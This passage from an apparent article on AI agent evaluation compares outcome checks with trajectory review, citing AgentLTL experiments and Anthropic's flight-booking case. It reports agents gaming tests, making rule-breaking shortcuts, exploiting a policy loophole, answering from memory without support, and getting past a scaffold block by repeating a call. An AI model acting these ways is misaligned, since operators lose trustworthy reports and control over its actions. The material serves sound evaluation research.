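### The closest study to a prompt edit

No published study seems to have edited one system prompt, run both versions repeatedly on the same tasks and aligned the full trajectories. The closest is an experiment in *AgentLTL*, in which three models answered 160 questions twice under each of two prompts. The questions were about where a function or class is defined in 16 open-source Python projects.

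The prompts differed only in a block of rules. The default version tells the agent to explore the project, read the code and not rely on memory. The strict version allows only names that appear in a file the agent has read, and tells it to say it doesn't know if it can't find the answer. The researchers counted an answer as supported if every file, function and other identifier in it came from a file the agent had read. The table gives the change from the default to the strict prompt.

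| Model | Correct answers (points) | Supported answers (points) | File reads per run | Refusals among supported answers, strict prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | −3.1 | +2.8 | +1.05 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +10.0 | +3.8 | +7.03 | 91.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.6 | +11.6 | +0.36 | 71.4 |

The main change under the strict prompt was that Gemma refused to answer in roughly 9% of runs. Counting only correct answers would suggest that the edit had no effect. The rise in supported answers is also misleading, since a refusal counts as supported because it contains no names to verify. Without refusals, only about 4% of Gemma's answers were supported under the strict prompt.

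Those refusals seem to have mostly replaced wrong answers, which many users would welcome. Counting correct, wrong and refused answers separately would be enough to find this without the trajectories. The trajectories also show that Gemma hardly read any more files, while the larger Qwen model read seven more per run.

The measure of support is strict. A path found in a directory listing doesn't count unless the agent also opened the file, and one unsupported name makes a long answer unsupported. Half of the larger Qwen model's answers under the default prompt were correct but unsupported, but the model may not have recalled all of them from memory. The study also compares totals instead of aligning steps, and it doesn't report how much two runs under the same prompt differed.

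### The case for judging outcomes alone

There are good reasons not to evaluate the agent's trajectory. The shop's customers want a refund, and few care which tools the agent called. Kim and colleagues point out that many requests have several valid trajectories, that comparing against a single reference penalises the others, and that writing down every valid one would be prohibitively expensive.

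Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice. For complex tasks, it recommends looser checks based on the outcome rather than enforcing a rigid sequence of tools. But it also suggests using a language model to judge whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely, which still requires reading the trajectory.

*AgentLTL* shows that a strict check on the route can be misleading. On a set of artificial procedures, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of calls. The researchers attribute many of the order violations in the study to shortcuts, such as making calls in parallel when the rules required them in sequence. A developer might consider some of those shortcuts an improvement.

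An agent can also fail a check because it found a better solution. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the customer. This is often a fair criticism of checks on the agent's route, but it can also apply to outcome checks, since the task came from τ²-bench, which grades the state of the database. The airline, however, might have preferred its agent not to exploit the loophole.

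Allowing several reference routes reduces the problem. Sahoo and colleagues merge at least five successful runs of a task into one graph and compare each new run with all the routes in it. An agent that finds a good but unrecorded route may still get a low score. Also, 13 of their 60 tasks had too few successful runs to build a graph.

The strongest argument for comparing outcomes is that a better check would reveal many of the hidden differences. The shop could compare all its records before and after each run, track the cost, and have the scaffold refuse calls that break a rule. These changes would catch only some of the seven kinds of difference.

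| Hidden difference | Would a better outcome check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Cost | Yes, from total tokens, calls and time |
| Rule broken on the way | Only if the scaffold can block the call or the violation changes the records |
| Side effect | Yes, if it changes a record that the check covers, but not if the agent only read private data |
| Answer without support | Not on the original task, but altered test data could expose it |
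| Gaming the test | Sometimes, with hidden tests and repaired test software |
| Changes that cancel out | Yes, between tasks, if the shop compares results task by task, but not within one task |
| Route that fails on other tasks | Only if the test set includes a task on which it fails |

*AgentLTL* tested a scaffold that blocked a call that broke the rules and warned the model, but allowed the call if the model repeated it. This improved compliance for five of seven models. A harsher version, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, left three of the seven less compliant than they were with no blocking. If the shop blocks refunds until the agent has read the policy, it should explain why in the error message and let the agent continue. It should also keep blocking the refund until the agent has read the policy, because repeating a request doesn't make it safe.

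To detect answers given without support from the policy, the shop could change the refund limit in its test copy and see whether the agent follows the new figure. An agent that answers from memory would use the old one. This test still checks the outcome, and it gives clearer evidence than a log showing that the agent opened the policy, because the agent might have ignored what it opened.

If the shop already knows about a difference, improving the check is usually better than comparing trajectories, because a check takes less work to maintain and leaves the agent free to find better routes. But someone has to know what to add. The block on early refunds and the test with an excluded order are obvious precautions once someone has read runs A and B side by side. Before that, the shop had no particular reason to improve the check, since both runs passed it.
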